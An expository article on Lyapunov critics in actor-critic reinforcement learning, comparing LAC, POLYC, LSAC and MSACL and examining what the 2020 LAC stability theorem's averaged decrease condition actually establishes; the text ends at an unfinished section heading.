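# Lyapunov critics in actor-critic reinforcement learning: what stability claims checked on sampled transitions establish

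## Stability, Lyapunov functions and actor-critic learning

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns to control something, such as a robot or a vehicle, by trying actions and recording how well each one works. A controller that scores well in training may still let the machine drift, oscillate or fall over when it starts from a state that training seldom reached. Control engineers can rule this out by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity much like energy that keeps falling wherever the system is within a region. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed in his 1892 doctoral thesis that a system settles at its target if such a quantity can be found.

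Several research groups have tried to combine Lyapunov functions with actor-critic learning by training a neural network, the Lyapunov critic, to behave like a Lyapunov function for a controller that is still learning. The best-known case is the Lyapunov-based Actor-Critic (LAC), which Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee*. Whether such training can provide the guarantee in that title depends on what "stability" means and on how many states the Lyapunov function must decrease at. Both questions have exact answers that predate reinforcement learning.

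### Stability of a controlled system

The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) uses a pole balancing on a moving cart as its running example. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the control input is the horizontal force on the cart. Time advances in steps. If the state is x and the input is u, the next state is x' = f(x, u), where f describes the system's dynamics. A controller π chooses the input from the state, so the next state depends only on the current one. The resulting system, x' = f(x, π(x)), is called the closed-loop system and is written x' = g(x) for short. The function g changes whenever the controller does.

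An equilibrium is a state x that the closed-loop system does not leave, meaning g(x) = x. Researchers usually shift the coordinates so that the target equilibrium is at x = 0. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025) note in *MSACL* that this setup also covers tracking a moving reference, with the tracking error as the state and zero error as the target.

The definitions of stability that follow are those of Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*. The equilibrium is stable if for every distance ε, however small, there is a distance δ such that a trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it for ever. It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and, in addition, every trajectory that starts close enough converges to it. (Exponential stability is stricter again, and sets a minimum rate for the convergence.)

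Converging to an equilibrium and staying close to it are separate properties. A controller that can turn an arm only clockwise, and slows it as it approaches a mark, brings the arm to the mark from any starting angle. But an arm that starts slightly past the mark goes almost all the way round first. No starting distance δ, however small, keeps the arm near the mark, so the equilibrium is not stable even though every trajectory converges to it. Even an asymptotically stable system can stray far before it converges. Under the update x' = 0.5x + 100y and y' = 0.5y, the state jumps from (0, 1) to (100, 0.5) before it shrinks to zero. *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024) points out that safety requires a set that trajectories never leave, because eventual convergence does not limit how far the system strays beforehand.

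The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the target. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) also requires that a trajectory starting in the set stay in it. The complete region always meets this requirement, because if a state leads to the target, so does the next state on its path. But usually only part of the region can be certified, and a trajectory can leave that part before converging to the target.

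### Lyapunov's conditions and why they work

Following trajectories for ever is impossible. Lyapunov's method replaces that task with a check on single steps. Let D be a region around the target and L a continuous function that gives a number for each state. In the discrete-time form that Bof and colleagues prove, the conditions are

- L(0) = 0, and L(x) > 0 at every other x in D;
- L(g(x)) − L(x) < 0 at every x in D other than 0.

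If both hold and g is locally Lipschitz (the distance between the successors of two nearby states is at most a constant times the distance between the states), the target is asymptotically stable. If the second line holds only with ≤, the target is guaranteed only to be stable. For example, a rotation about the origin keeps the squared distance constant, so a state that starts near the origin stays near it but never converges to it.

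The second line is the decrease condition. Much recent work also requires a margin. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), requires L(g(x)) − L(x) ≤ −κL(x) for some κ > 0, so that L loses at least a fraction κ of its value at each step.

In a one-dimensional example, the system is x' = x + u and the controller is u = −0.2x, so x' = 0.8x. The candidate Lyapunov function L = x² has the value (0.8x)² = 0.64x² at the next state, a change of −0.36x². This change is negative at every x except zero, and κ is 0.36. Starting from x = 1, L takes the values 1, 0.64, 0.41, 0.26 and so on, approaching zero.

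With a margin, the proof that the state converges takes two lines, which Zhang and colleagues write out. Applying the condition n times gives L(xₙ) ≤ (1 − κ)ⁿ L(x₀). If L also lies between two multiples of the squared distance, a₁‖x‖² ≤ L(x) ≤ a₂‖x‖², then

‖xₙ‖ ≤ √(a₂/a₁) · (1 − κ)^(n/2) · ‖x₀‖.

In the example, a₁ and a₂ are both 1 and the square root of 0.64 is 0.8, so the upper bound on the distance after n steps is 0.8ⁿ times its initial value, and the distance equals this bound exactly. When a₁ and a₂ differ, the ratio a₂/a₁ limits how far the distance can rise above its initial value before it shrinks.

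Without a margin, a decrease at every step does not by itself prove convergence, because L could keep falling yet level off above zero, as 1 + 1/t does. Bof and colleagues rule this out by contradiction. Suppose L levelled off at some c > 0 along a trajectory. The state would then remain in a shell around the target, a closed and bounded set that excludes the target. The one-step decrease is continuous and positive on this set, so it has a smallest value γ > 0. Once L is within γ of c, the next step takes it below c, a contradiction. The argument needs L to decrease from every state in the shell, so observing L fall along one trajectory would not establish that such a γ exists.

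### Why the state cannot leave a sublevel set

The same conditions also ensure that a trajectory that starts close to the target stays close. A sublevel set of L is the set of states where L is at most some number c. In the example, the sublevel set for c = 4 is the interval from −2 to 2. If the state is in the set and L falls, L is still below c at the next state, so that state is also in the set, and the same holds at every later step. Such a set is called forward invariant. Berkenkamp and colleagues state the resulting theorem that if L decreases at every state of a sublevel set other than the target, every trajectory that starts in the set stays there and converges to the target. The set is then a certified part of the region of attraction.

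When a system moves in steps, its state can jump out of the region where L has been checked and land where L happens to be low. This cannot happen with L = x², which grows with distance from zero, but a neural network does not have this shape by default. Suppose L has been checked only between −1 and 1, and the controller sends a state near 1 to 5, where the network's output is 0.1. L has decreased even though the system has left the checked region. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid this by taking the sublevel set in the whole state space. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), who work with a bounded box in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, explicitly require that the next state from every state in the certified set lie in the box. Bof and colleagues assume in their proof, without comment, that the next state stays in the region. This is harmless very near the target,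 because g is continuous and nearby states cannot jump far, but for a region of a stated size it has to be checked.

A decrease in L throughout D does not make all of D safe. A state near the edge may step out of D while L falls, and L is not known to decrease outside D. The usual remedy is to claim only the largest sublevel set of L that fits inside D, but this can leave out states that also converge. Yang and colleagues give the example of a two-coordinate system with x' = 0.9x on the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, where L is the squared distance from the origin. The largest sublevel set that fits is the unit disc, which covers about 79 per cent of the square, although each step shrinks the square into itself and every point in it converges to the origin.

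### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses different terms for the same setup. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, matches control theory's plant, controller and cost to environment, agent and negative reward. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action, and a cost (the negative of a reward) for each step. The policy plays the role of the controller and may choose actions at random. Since the next state may also be random, the decrease condition at a state becomes a condition on the expected value of L one step later.

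A policy's value function gives the expected total cost from each state onward. This total usually weights the cost k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that later costs count for less and the sum stays finite. For x' = 0.8x with cost x² and γ = 0.99, the value function is about 2.73x².

This is a multiple of x², which hints at why people looking for Lyapunov functions turn to value functions. Without discounting, the value at x is the cost at x plus the value at the next state, so each step lowers the value by exactly the cost at x. Berkenkamp and colleagues conclude that value functions are Lyapunov functions when the cost is positive away from the target. Discounting weakens this result. Rearranging the discounted version of the same equation shows that the value V falls only where the cost at x exceeds (1 − γ)V(x). This condition can fail in states where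 the immediate cost is small and the large costs come much later.

An actor-critic method trains two modules together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates a value function, whose estimates show which of the actor's choices turned out better or worse than expected (*Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems*, 2025). A Lyapunov critic replaces this critic or is used alongside it. Many of these methods draw training batches from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (state, action, cost, next state), so most of a batch may come from earlier policies.

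The stationary distribution of a policy is the distribution of states that stays the same after one more step. In well-behaved cases, a long run approaches it from any starting state. For example, if a random push with standard deviation 0.1 is added at each step to the system x' = 0.8x, the state eventually varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.17. Data from a long run would contain very few states near 1.

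Lyapunov functions are also used in reinforcement learning to keep an expected cumulative cost under a limit, as in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018). Staying under that limit is a different property from stability.

### A decrease on average, at samples, or everywhere

For x' = 0.8x, one line of algebra gave the sign of L(x') − L(x) at every x. Model-free reinforcement learning has no such formula, so the only way to find out where an action leads from a given state is to bring the system to that state, take the action and look. A recorded transition is enough to compute L(x') − L(x) at that one state, which makes the discrete-time condition convenient for learning, as Kushwaha and Biron observe. But a region contains infinitely many states, so checking the condition from data alone would mean verifying what Han and colleagues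 call "infinite inequalities". Chang and Gao (2021), whose *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* builds on LAC, accept that a learner with only sampled transitions cannot certify its critic as a Lyapunov function in the standard sense.

A method can therefore aim for one of three things. The first is an averaged condition, a single inequality on the mean change of L over some distribution of states, which Han and colleagues use. The second is sampled enforcement, which penalises or constrains violations at the collected transitions. The third is a verified decrease, a proof that L decreases at every state of a stated region for a stated model of the system. Neural-network verifiers are used to attempt such proofs, and only this third approach establishes the decrease that Lyapunov's theorem assumes.

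An averaged decrease condition can hold even when some starting states never reach the target. In the small example, where x' = 0.8x, the mean change of x² is −0.12 for states drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. If the controller fails between 0.5 and 0.6 and leaves the state where it is, the mean change is still about −0.115, so an averaged condition with a slightly smaller margin holds. (Steep ramps at either end of this interval would keep the map continuous and hardly alter the figures.) But states in the interval never move, and some larger states enter it on their way down, so about a fifth of the starting states never reach the target.

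Sampling would expose that flaw, since one state in twenty lies in the gap. But if the gap runs only from 0.5 to 0.5002, a thousand random samples will miss it about nine times in ten. L then decreases from every sampled state, yet a system that starts in the gap still stays there forever. Extending the result to the states between the samples requires another fact about the system, such as a limit on how fast the change in L can vary across states.

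Real training data are less evenly spread than this because they come from the states the policy visited. Kushwaha and Biron warn that a learned critic may behave like a Lyapunov function only on the states in its training data. The policy also keeps changing, so an old transition may record an action that the current policy would not take in that state. That transition then doesn't contain the next state needed to check the decrease condition for the current policy.

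## How the Lyapunov critic is trained and used

In LAC, the critic takes both the state and the action as inputs, which lets the algorithm reuse transitions that earlier policies produced. Each transition consists of a state s, an action a, the cost c of the step and the next state s′. The critic's output L_c(s, a) is a score for taking action a in state s and following the current policy from the next step on. The stored s′ is a true outcome of taking a in s, no matter which policy chose a. The algorithm uses the current policy only at s′, to compute the action that policy would take. Averaging L_c over the current policy's actions gives L(s), a function of the state alone, which is the candidate Lyapunov function.

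Han and colleagues run the policy for an episode, add its transitions to the replay buffer, and then make a series of updates. Each update uses a random batch of 256 stored transitions to adjust the critic, the policy and two multipliers that weight the terms of the policy's objective.

### A critic fitted to future costs

The critic has the form

L_c(s, a) = f(s, a)ᵀ f(s, a),

where f is a neural network with 16 outputs. L_c is the sum of the squares of these outputs, so it is never negative. The squares do not ensure that L_c is zero at the target or positive everywhere else, and both properties depend on training. (A later algorithm by Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, uses (f(s) − f(0))² + σc(s), which has both properties whatever the weights, but it still imposes one averaged condition, now on freshly collected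 trajectories.)

The critic gets its shape from regression. Each update reduces the mean of ½(L_c(s, a) − target)² over the batch, and Han and colleagues use two different targets. One is a discounted value function,

target = c + γ max L_c′(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the next action a′. L_c′ is a copy of the critic that moves only 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current weights at each update, so the target changes slowly. The maximum is an odd choice for a cost, because it selects the worst next action. A value function for the current policy would use the action that this policy takes at s′.

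The other target is the expected sum of the costs over a fixed horizon, c₀ + c₁ + … + c_N, starting from the present step. According to Han and colleagues, the value function accounts for costs further ahead and generally gives better performance on complicated systems, but it is hard to estimate. They say the finite sum gives the network an explicit target, but the target's variance grows with N. They use N = 5 for balancing a pole on a cart, and a value function with γ = 0.995 for simulated running robots.

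For the earlier example, x′ = 0.8x with cost x², the choice makes little difference. The sum with N = 5 is about 2.59x², the discounted value function is about 2.73x², and both are Lyapunov functions for this system.

Neither target contains the decrease condition. LAC trains the critic to predict costs and relies on the policy to make the predicted cost fall from one step to the next.

### A constraint on the mean change

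Most actor-critic methods tell the policy to maximise reward. LAC instead looks for any policy that satisfies two constraints,

mean of [L_c(s′, π(s′)) − L_c(s, a) + α₃c] ≤ 0,

−mean of log π(a|s) ≥ H,

where each mean runs over the batch. The first is an averaged condition, a sampled version of the inequality in Han and colleagues' stability theorem. The constant α₃ sets the margin, so a larger α₃ calls for a larger average fall in L_c. The second constraint keeps the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its actions are, above a floor H so that it continues to explore. Han and colleagues took it from Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that rewards the policy for randomness as well as for performance.

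To train the policy by gradient descent, LAC combines the constraints into one objective to minimise:

J = mean of [β(log π(a|s) + H) + λ(L_c(s′, π(s′)) − L_c(s, a) + α₃c)].

The multipliers β and λ are never negative. The β term spreads the policy's probability over more actions. The λ term has three parts, and only L_c(s′, π(s′)) changes with the policy, because the other two use the stored action and the stored cost. The gradient of L_c(s′, π(s′)) moves the policy towards actions with lower L_c at s′, whether L_c rose or fell on that transition. Han and colleagues deliberately left L_c(s, a) out of the gradient. If L_c(s, a) depended on the policy, gradient descent could also satisfy the constraint by moving the policy towards actions that raise L_c at the current state, which would work against stabilisation.

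The stored parts still matter because they help set λ. After each batch, LAC updates the multiplier by

λ ← max(0, λ + δ × batch mean of [L_c(s′, π(s′)) − L_c(s, a) + α₃c]),

where δ is a learning rate. While the constraint fails, λ grows and the push towards lower L_c gets stronger, up to a cap of 1 that Han and colleagues add to avoid overlarge steps. While the constraint holds, λ shrinks. At λ = 0 the decrease term vanishes from the objective and the policy receives only the entropy push. The multiplier β follows the same rule for the entropy constraint.

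Training stops when the batch constraint is met. Han and colleagues also treat λ falling to zero as a sign that the stability condition holds.

### How strict the constraint is

The finite-sum target shows what α₃ requires. Suppose the critic predicts the current policy's costs exactly and N = 5. Then L_c(s, a) is c₀ + … + c₅ and its value one step later is c₁ + … + c₆. Most terms cancel, and the quantity inside the constraint becomes

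c₆ − (1 − α₃)c₀.

With α₃ = 0.1, the constraint requires the mean cost six steps ahead to be at most 90 per cent of the mean cost now. With α₃ = 1, the second term disappears, and since costs are never negative, the constraint can hold only if the cost six steps ahead is always zero. The same problem arises at α₃ = 1 with a discounted value function, because the quantity inside the constraint is then (1 − γ)L_c(s′, π(s′)).

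Han and colleagues list α₃ = 1.0 for all seven of their tasks. Staa (2024) reimplemented LAC for *Stability guarantees for learning based effort control in rigid robotics manipulators* and found that the released code used 0.1. When Staa trained with α₃ = 1.0 on four of the tasks, λ settled to zero only in FetchReach, where a robot arm moves its gripper to a chosen point. Staa suspects a misprint and suggests that stricter values need longer training. With an accurate critic, longer training would be enough at 1.0 only if the policy also brought the cost to zero within the horizon. But a learned critic has errors, which can push the batch mean up or down.

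### An averaged constraint and a per-sample penalty

Other Lyapunov critics replace LAC's single mean with a penalty at each transition. A batch of three transitions in which L changes by −1.0, −0.4 and +0.5 shows the difference, with the margin left out for now.

The mean change is (−1.0 − 0.4 + 0.5)/3 = −0.3, so the averaged constraint holds. LAC would lower λ after this batch even though L rose on the third transition. Adding a margin term α₃c that averages 0.2 would bring the total to −0.1, and the constraint would still hold.

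A per-sample penalty applies max(0, change) to each transition before averaging. For the three transitions, the penalties are 0, 0 and 0.5, and their mean is about 0.17. The large fall in L on the first transition cannot offset the rise on the third, because any fall counts as zero. The mean penalty is zero only if L does not rise on any transition in the batch. The mean change is then also zero or less, but a batch whose mean change is zero or less can still include a rise, as this one does.

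The two schemes also train the policy differently. In LAC, all three transitions contribute to the gradient, each with weight λ, so their contributions shrink as λ falls. Under the penalty, only the third contributes. Adding a margin can make other transitions contribute too. If L must fall by at least 0.5, the penalties become 0, 0.1 and 1.0, so the second transition counts as a violation even though L fell.

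### Training the critic on the decrease condition

Chang and Gao drop both the sum of squares and the cost target. Their algorithm, POLYC (Policy Optimization with Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics), starts with an ordinary network V(s) with random weights and trains it directly on Lyapunov's conditions. The loss, which they call the Lyapunov risk, is

mean of [max(0, −V(s)) + max(0, (V(s′) − V(s))/Δt)] + V(0)²,

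where Δt is the time between s and s′. The first term penalises negative values, the second penalises any rise in V along a sampled transition, and the third penalises a non-zero value at the target. The reward plays no part in this loss. Chang and Gao wanted engineers to be free to design rewards for other purposes, and they argue that a network without a built-in form can fit a system's behaviour more closely.

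The risk is zero for any true Lyapunov function, but also for the function that is zero everywhere, because that function is never negative, never rises, and is zero at the target. It gives the policy no information about which states are better. Gradient descent from random weights does not necessarily converge to this function, but a low risk alone does not rule out a nearly flat critic.

Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, add a minimum rate of decrease μ > 0. Their algorithm, Lyapunov Soft Actor-Critic (LSAC), trains a network L(s, a) on

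mean of [max(0, −L(s, a)) + max(0, ΔL + μ)] + L(s_G, π(s_G))²,

ΔL = (L(s′, π(s′)) − L(s, a))/Δt,

where s_G is the target state. The zero function now incurs a penalty of μ on every transition. By changing μ, the designer can also control how steep the critic is and how strongly it affects the policy.

A Lyapunov function cannot fall by at least a fixed amount at every step if the state approaches the target without ever reaching it. Under x′ = 0.8x, for example, the state approaches zero forever. A non-negative function can fall by that amount only finitely many times, so the requirement must fail at some states near zero. If L = x² and the required fall per step is 0.01, it fails wherever |x| is below about 0.17.

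Gill and Constantiescu conclude that the loss with μ cannot reach zero, because L is already at its minimum at the target. They therefore train with μ and then check the conditions with μ = 0. But elsewhere in the paper they list convergence to zero of the loss with μ as one way to certify stability, even though their own argument rules out such convergence.

MSACL avoids this conflict with a proportional margin. Zhang and colleagues require V to lose a fraction κ = 0.15 of its value at each step, so the required fall shrinks along with V. They also add the penalty

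max(0, a₁‖x‖² − V(x)) + max(0, V(x) − a₂‖x‖²),

with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 2. This pushes V to lie between the squared distance from the target and twice that distance squared, which excludes the zero function. As with the other penalties, it acts only at the sampled states.

MSACL trains on sequences of n consecutive transitions, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. Each later state xₖ gets the label +1 if

‖xₖ‖ ≤ √(a₂/a₁) · (1 − κ)^(k/2) · ‖x₀‖,

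and −1 otherwise. This is the distance bound that follows from the decrease condition together with the two quadratics. If xₖ breaks the bound, no function between those quadratics could have fallen at the required rate from x₀ to xₖ.

The bound is loose at first. With these constants, a state can be 30 per cent further from the target after one step, or 2 per cent further after four, and still be labelled +1. From the fifth step on, the state must be closer than it was at the start to get that label, by about 6 per cent at the fifth step. A single transition would therefore be weak evidence of convergence, which is one reason to use longer sequences.

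The label then enters the critic's loss through

max(0, label × (V(xₖ) − (1 − κ)ᵏV(x₀))).

Training penalises V(xₖ) for being above the required level when the label is +1, and for being below it when the label is −1. The critic therefore learns to violate the decrease condition on sequences where the state did not shrink. POLYC and LSAC train their critics to decrease on every sampled transition, including those where a poor policy is moving the system away from the target. Zhang and colleagues introduced the labels because early training produces many such sequences, and a critic trained to decrease on them would be unreliable.

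MSACL averages these losses over the steps of a sequence, with weights that shrink as k grows. Losses at early steps depend heavily on a critic that may still be inaccurate, while losses at later steps contain more information about convergence but also more accumulated randomness.

### Learning from earlier policies

POLYC's critic takes only the state as input, so it cannot account for a stored action that the current policy would not take. Chang and Gao therefore treat POLYC as an on-policy method, in which the critic is trained on data from the policy it evaluates, and accept that this uses data inefficiently.

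LSAC again gives the critic the action as an input, as LAC does. The stored action a led to the stored next state s′, and the current policy chooses the next action π(s′). Gill and Constantiescu then average L(s, a) over the current policy's actions to get a function of the state, and state that a decrease in L(s, a) is sufficient for that function to decrease. This holds if the inequality is true for the actions that the current policy takes at s. A replay buffer may contain only other actions at that state, or no transition from it.

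MSACL keeps a critic that takes only the state as input, and it reweights old data so that sequences the current policy would be unlikely to produce count for less. When it stores a transition, it also stores the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action. Later it divides the current policy's probability for that action by the stored one, caps the ratio at 1, and multiplies the capped ratios along the sequence to get the weight. If the ratios for three steps are 0.5, 0.8 and 2, the weight is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4.

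The cap prevents a few sequences from dominating the loss, but it makes the correction incomplete because an action that has become twice as likely gets no extra weight. Reweighting also cannot add states that are missing from the buffer.

### How the critic changes the policy

POLYC, LSAC and MSACL all keep the ordinary reward and add a decrease term to it. POLYC builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update. PPO estimates an advantage for each action, a measure of how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result in that state. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely. POLYC replaces the advantage A with

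(1 − w)A + w · min(0, −(V(s′) − V(s))/Δt),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. If V rises, the second term is negative and makes the action less attractive. If V falls, the term is zero, so a large fall earns no bonus.

Suppose A is 0.3, V rises at a rate of 0.5, and w is 0.5. The combined advantage is 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.1, so PPO makes the action less likely, even though the reward alone would have made it more likely. If A is 0.6 instead, the combined advantage is +0.05 and PPO makes the action more likely despite the rise in V. Chang and Gao also tried adjusting w during training, but saw little difference in performance and left this step out.

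LSAC adds its penalty to SAC's loss, which becomes

mean of [β(log π(a|s) + H) − Q(s, a) + w · max(0, ΔL + μ)].

Q is the usual critic, which estimates future reward. The last term is zero when L falls at a rate of at least μ. Otherwise, its gradient passes through L(s′, π(s′)) and shows how to change the action at the next state to lower L, much as in LAC. POLYC has no such gradient because it uses the measured change in V only to score the action the policy took. Gill and Constantiescu also built LPPO, a PPO version that uses the same kind of critic with freshly collected data and subtracts the penalty from the advantage.

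POLYC and LSAC put fixed weights on violations, so a violation can persist if it brings enough reward. LAC has no competing reward, and its multiplier keeps growing, up to a cap, while the averaged constraint fails. POLYC and LSAC therefore define violations more strictly than LAC, but they do not require training to continue until the violations disappear.

MSACL gives credit for falling faster than required as well as penalising slower falls. For each step of a sequence it computes

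Aₖ = (1 − κ)ᵏV(x₀) − V(xₖ),

which is positive when V has fallen by more than the required amount. It then takes a weighted average over the steps and uses the result as an advantage in a PPO-style term, alongside SAC's terms for reward and entropy. Because Aₖ can have either sign, a large fall at one step can cancel a shortfall at another step of the same sequence. The critic's loss has no such cancellation, since it applies max(0, ·) to each step before averaging. For this term Zhang and colleagues correct only the probability of the first action, because multiplying ratios along the whole sequence while the policy is changing could make the updates unstable.

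| Method | Source of the critic | Decrease term for the policy | Averaged or per sample | Data used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | Regression on a discounted value function or an N-step sum of costs | Constraint on L_c(s′, π(s′)) − L_c(s, a) + α₃c, with an adjustable multiplier | Averaged over the batch | Replay buffer |
| POLYC | Lyapunov risk, with an unrestricted network of the state | Penalty for any rise in V, added to the PPO advantage | Per sample | Current policy |
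| LSAC | Lyapunov risk with minimum rate μ, with a network of state and action | Penalty for falling more slowly than μ, added to the SAC loss | Per sample | Replay buffer |
| MSACL | Labelled decrease over n steps, with penalties for leaving two quadratic bounds | Credit or penalty relative to a proportional fall in V | Per step for the critic; averaged over each sequence for the policy | Replay buffer of n-step sequences, reweighted |

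## The 2020 stability theorem and what its inequality says

LAC's constraint on the batch mean estimates an inequality in a stability theorem, and the guarantee in the title of Han and colleagues' paper rests on that theorem. In the theorem, the mean is taken over infinitely long trajectories of one fixed policy, not over a batch of stored transitions. A few lines of algebra show that even this ideal form of the inequality does not depend on which Lyapunov function is used.

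### What the theorem assumes and concludes

Let c_π(s) be the expected cost of one step from state s under policy π. Han and colleagues define it in stabilisation tasks, where the target is the zero state, as the expected distance of the next state from zero. In tracking tasks, where only some coordinates have to follow a reference, it is the expected distance of those coordinates from the reference at the next step.

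A system is stable in mean cost if there is a positive number b such that the mean of c_π(s_t) tends to zero as t grows whenever the starting state s₀ satisfies c_π(s₀) ≤ b. Han and colleagues call this equivalent to mean square stability, in which the mean of the squared distance tends to zero. The two conditions are equivalent if the state stays in a bounded region. Otherwise mean square stability is stricter, because squaring gives more weight to rare, very distant states.

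The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The system has a unique stationary distribution q, and the distribution of the state at time t converges to q when the starting state comes from the start distribution ρ.
- The density of ρ is positive at every state with c_π(s) ≤ b, so any of these states can occur as a start.
- The density of the state stays below a constant M at all times. (This assumption appears only inside the proof.)

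Suppose there are a function L and positive constants α₁, α₂ and α₃ such that

α₁c_π(s) ≤ L(s) ≤ α₂c_π(s) at every state s,

mean over μ of [L(s′) − L(s)] ≤ −α₃ × mean over μ of c_π(s).

By the theorem, the system is then stable in mean cost. The distribution μ is the average of the state distributions over all time steps, from 0 onward. Han and colleagues call it the sampling distribution, because drawing a state from μ is like taking the state at a random moment in a very long run.

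The bounds on L must hold at every state, but they are easy to satisfy. For example, L = c_π satisfies them with α₁ = α₂ = 1. Only the averaged inequality has to be checked on data.

### The case for a single inequality

Earlier stability conditions for Markov chains require checking a separate inequality at every state, which Han and colleagues want to avoid. Control engineers who have a model can often reduce these to one inequality about the model's parameters, but a model-free learner cannot do this without one.

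They also consider two alternatives. In the first, Berkenkamp and colleagues learn a model and check the decrease on a grid of points, which becomes impractical as the number of coordinates grows. With ten values per coordinate, a grid has 10,000 points for a cart-pole, which has four coordinates, and 10¹⁷ points for a system with 17. The second is a result about controllers that are optimal for a discounted cost. It requires a discount factor close to 1, and a trained neural network usually can't be guaranteed to be optimal.

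A sample mean avoids both problems. It requires no model, and its error shrinks with the number of independent samples at a rate that does not depend on the number of coordinates. It also provides a gradient for training the policy. These are good reasons to want a theorem based on an average, provided the average retains enough information about the individual states.

### How the proof works

The proof assumes that the state distribution converges to q. If a sequence converges, its running average converges to the same limit. The sampling distribution μ is the limit of the running average of the state distributions, so μ equals q.

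Next, Han and colleagues write the mean change in L as an average over time. Let E L_t be the mean of L at time t, starting from ρ. The average change is

(1/N) [(E L₁ − E L₀) + (E L₂ − E L₁) + … + (E L_{N+1} − E L_N)] = (1/N)(E L_{N+1} − E L₀),

because all the terms in between cancel. Moving the limit in N outside the integral over states takes a theorem from analysis, the dominated convergence theorem. It requires a single function with a finite integral that lies above every function in the sequence. Han and colleagues use Mα₂c_π(s), which is where the bound M on the densities comes in. This function does have a finite integral if the states and costs are bounded. On an unbounded state space it generally does not, because the cost grows with distance from the target.

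L is never negative, so the averaged inequality now gives

α₃ × (limit of the mean cost) ≤ limit of (1/N) E L₀ = 0.

The mean cost from the start distribution therefore tends to zero.

The last step extends the result from the start distribution to each individual start. Suppose the mean cost from some start s₀ in the region tended to a positive number or to infinity. Han and colleagues argue that because ρ(s₀) is positive, this start would keep the overall mean cost above zero, which contradicts the previous result.

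### Why the mean change is always zero

Once μ equals q, the left side of the averaged inequality is already known. If s has the stationary distribution q, then s′ has it too, so L(s′) and L(s) have the same mean. As long as this mean is finite, the mean change is zero for every function L, and the inequality becomes

0 ≤ −α₃ × mean of c_π under q.

Costs are never negative, so this holds only if the stationary mean cost is zero. Whether it holds does not depend on the choice of L or the size of α₃, so the result is the same for an L that falls at every state and an L that rises at many states.

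The conclusion about the start distribution doesn't need L either. The state distribution converges to q by assumption, so if the cost is bounded and continuous, the mean cost converges to its mean under q, which is zero. For such costs, this part of the theorem amounts to the claim that the mean cost tends to zero if the long-run cost is zero.

The earlier example with noise shows what happens when the long-run cost is positive. Let x′ = 0.8x + w, where w is a normally distributed push with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. From a given x, the expected change in x² is

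−0.36x² + 0.01.

On average x² falls if |x| is above about 0.167 and rises if |x| is below it. Under the stationary distribution the mean of x² is 0.01/0.36, or about 0.028, so the mean change in x² is zero. The mean of |x| is about 0.133, and so is the mean cost, because the next state has the same distribution as the present one. The inequality therefore requires 0 ≤ −0.133α₃, which is false for every positive α₃. No L can satisfy it, even though the controller brings the state close to zero from any start.

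The theorem correctly excludes this system, since its mean cost does not tend to zero. But the same calculation excludes every stabilisation task in which random pushes continue at the target. LAC's own policies can cause such pushes, because the entropy constraint encourages them to keep choosing random actions. If those actions have any effect at the target, the state cannot stay there.

The average change in L can be negative over a distribution that is not stationary. For x′ = 0.8x without noise, the mean change of x² is −0.12 when x is uniform between −1 and 1. This distribution is not stationary, because after one step the states lie between −0.8 and 0.8. Over N steps of a run, the average change is the total change in the mean of L divided by N. If L is bounded, this average approaches zero as the run gets longer, however well the controller works.

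An average under q can still be useful if an inequality already holds at every state. Suppose the expected value of L(s′) from every state s is at most L(s) − α₃c_π(s) + K, where K is a constant that allows for noise. Averaging both sides under q then shows that the stationary mean cost is at most K/α₃. In the noisy example, the same argument with x² in place of the cost gives 0.01/0.36, which is exactly the stationary mean of x². The choice of L matters here because L must satisfy the inequality at each state.

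### Bounded densities rule out convergence

The assumption that the densities are bounded causes a separate problem. Take a state x on a line, with a density that is never above M. The interval from −1/(4M) to 1/(4M) has length 1/(2M), so it contains at most half of the probability. At least half lies further from zero than 1/(4M), and therefore

mean of |x| ≥ ½ × 1/(4M) = 1/(8M).

(The smallest possible mean is in fact 1/(4M), for a uniform density of height M.) In the noisy example, the stationary density peaks at about 2.4, so the mean of |x| must be at least 0.052; its actual value is 0.133.

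If the density bound M is the same at all times, the mean distance from zero is always at least 1/(8M), so it cannot tend to zero. The same argument works in more dimensions with a small ball in place of the interval. In a stabilisation task the cost is the expected distance of the next state, so the bounded-density assumption contradicts the theorem's conclusion. The theorem is then only vacuously true, because no system meets all of its conditions.

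Tracking tasks have the same difficulty if q has a density. Han and colleagues ask several simulated robots to run at 1 metre per second, with the squared speed error as the cost. States with a speed of exactly 1 fill no volume, so a distribution with a density gives them zero probability, and the mean cost is positive. (A legged robot whose speed rises and falls a little with each stride would fail in any case.)

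An earlier draft suggests how the assumption got into the proof. In May 2020 Han and colleagues justified the same step by saying that the density is at most 1. That is true of a probability, but a density can be larger. A uniform density on an interval of length 0.1, for example, equals 10. In the version published that October, they instead assumed that the density is bounded.

### What remains after a repair

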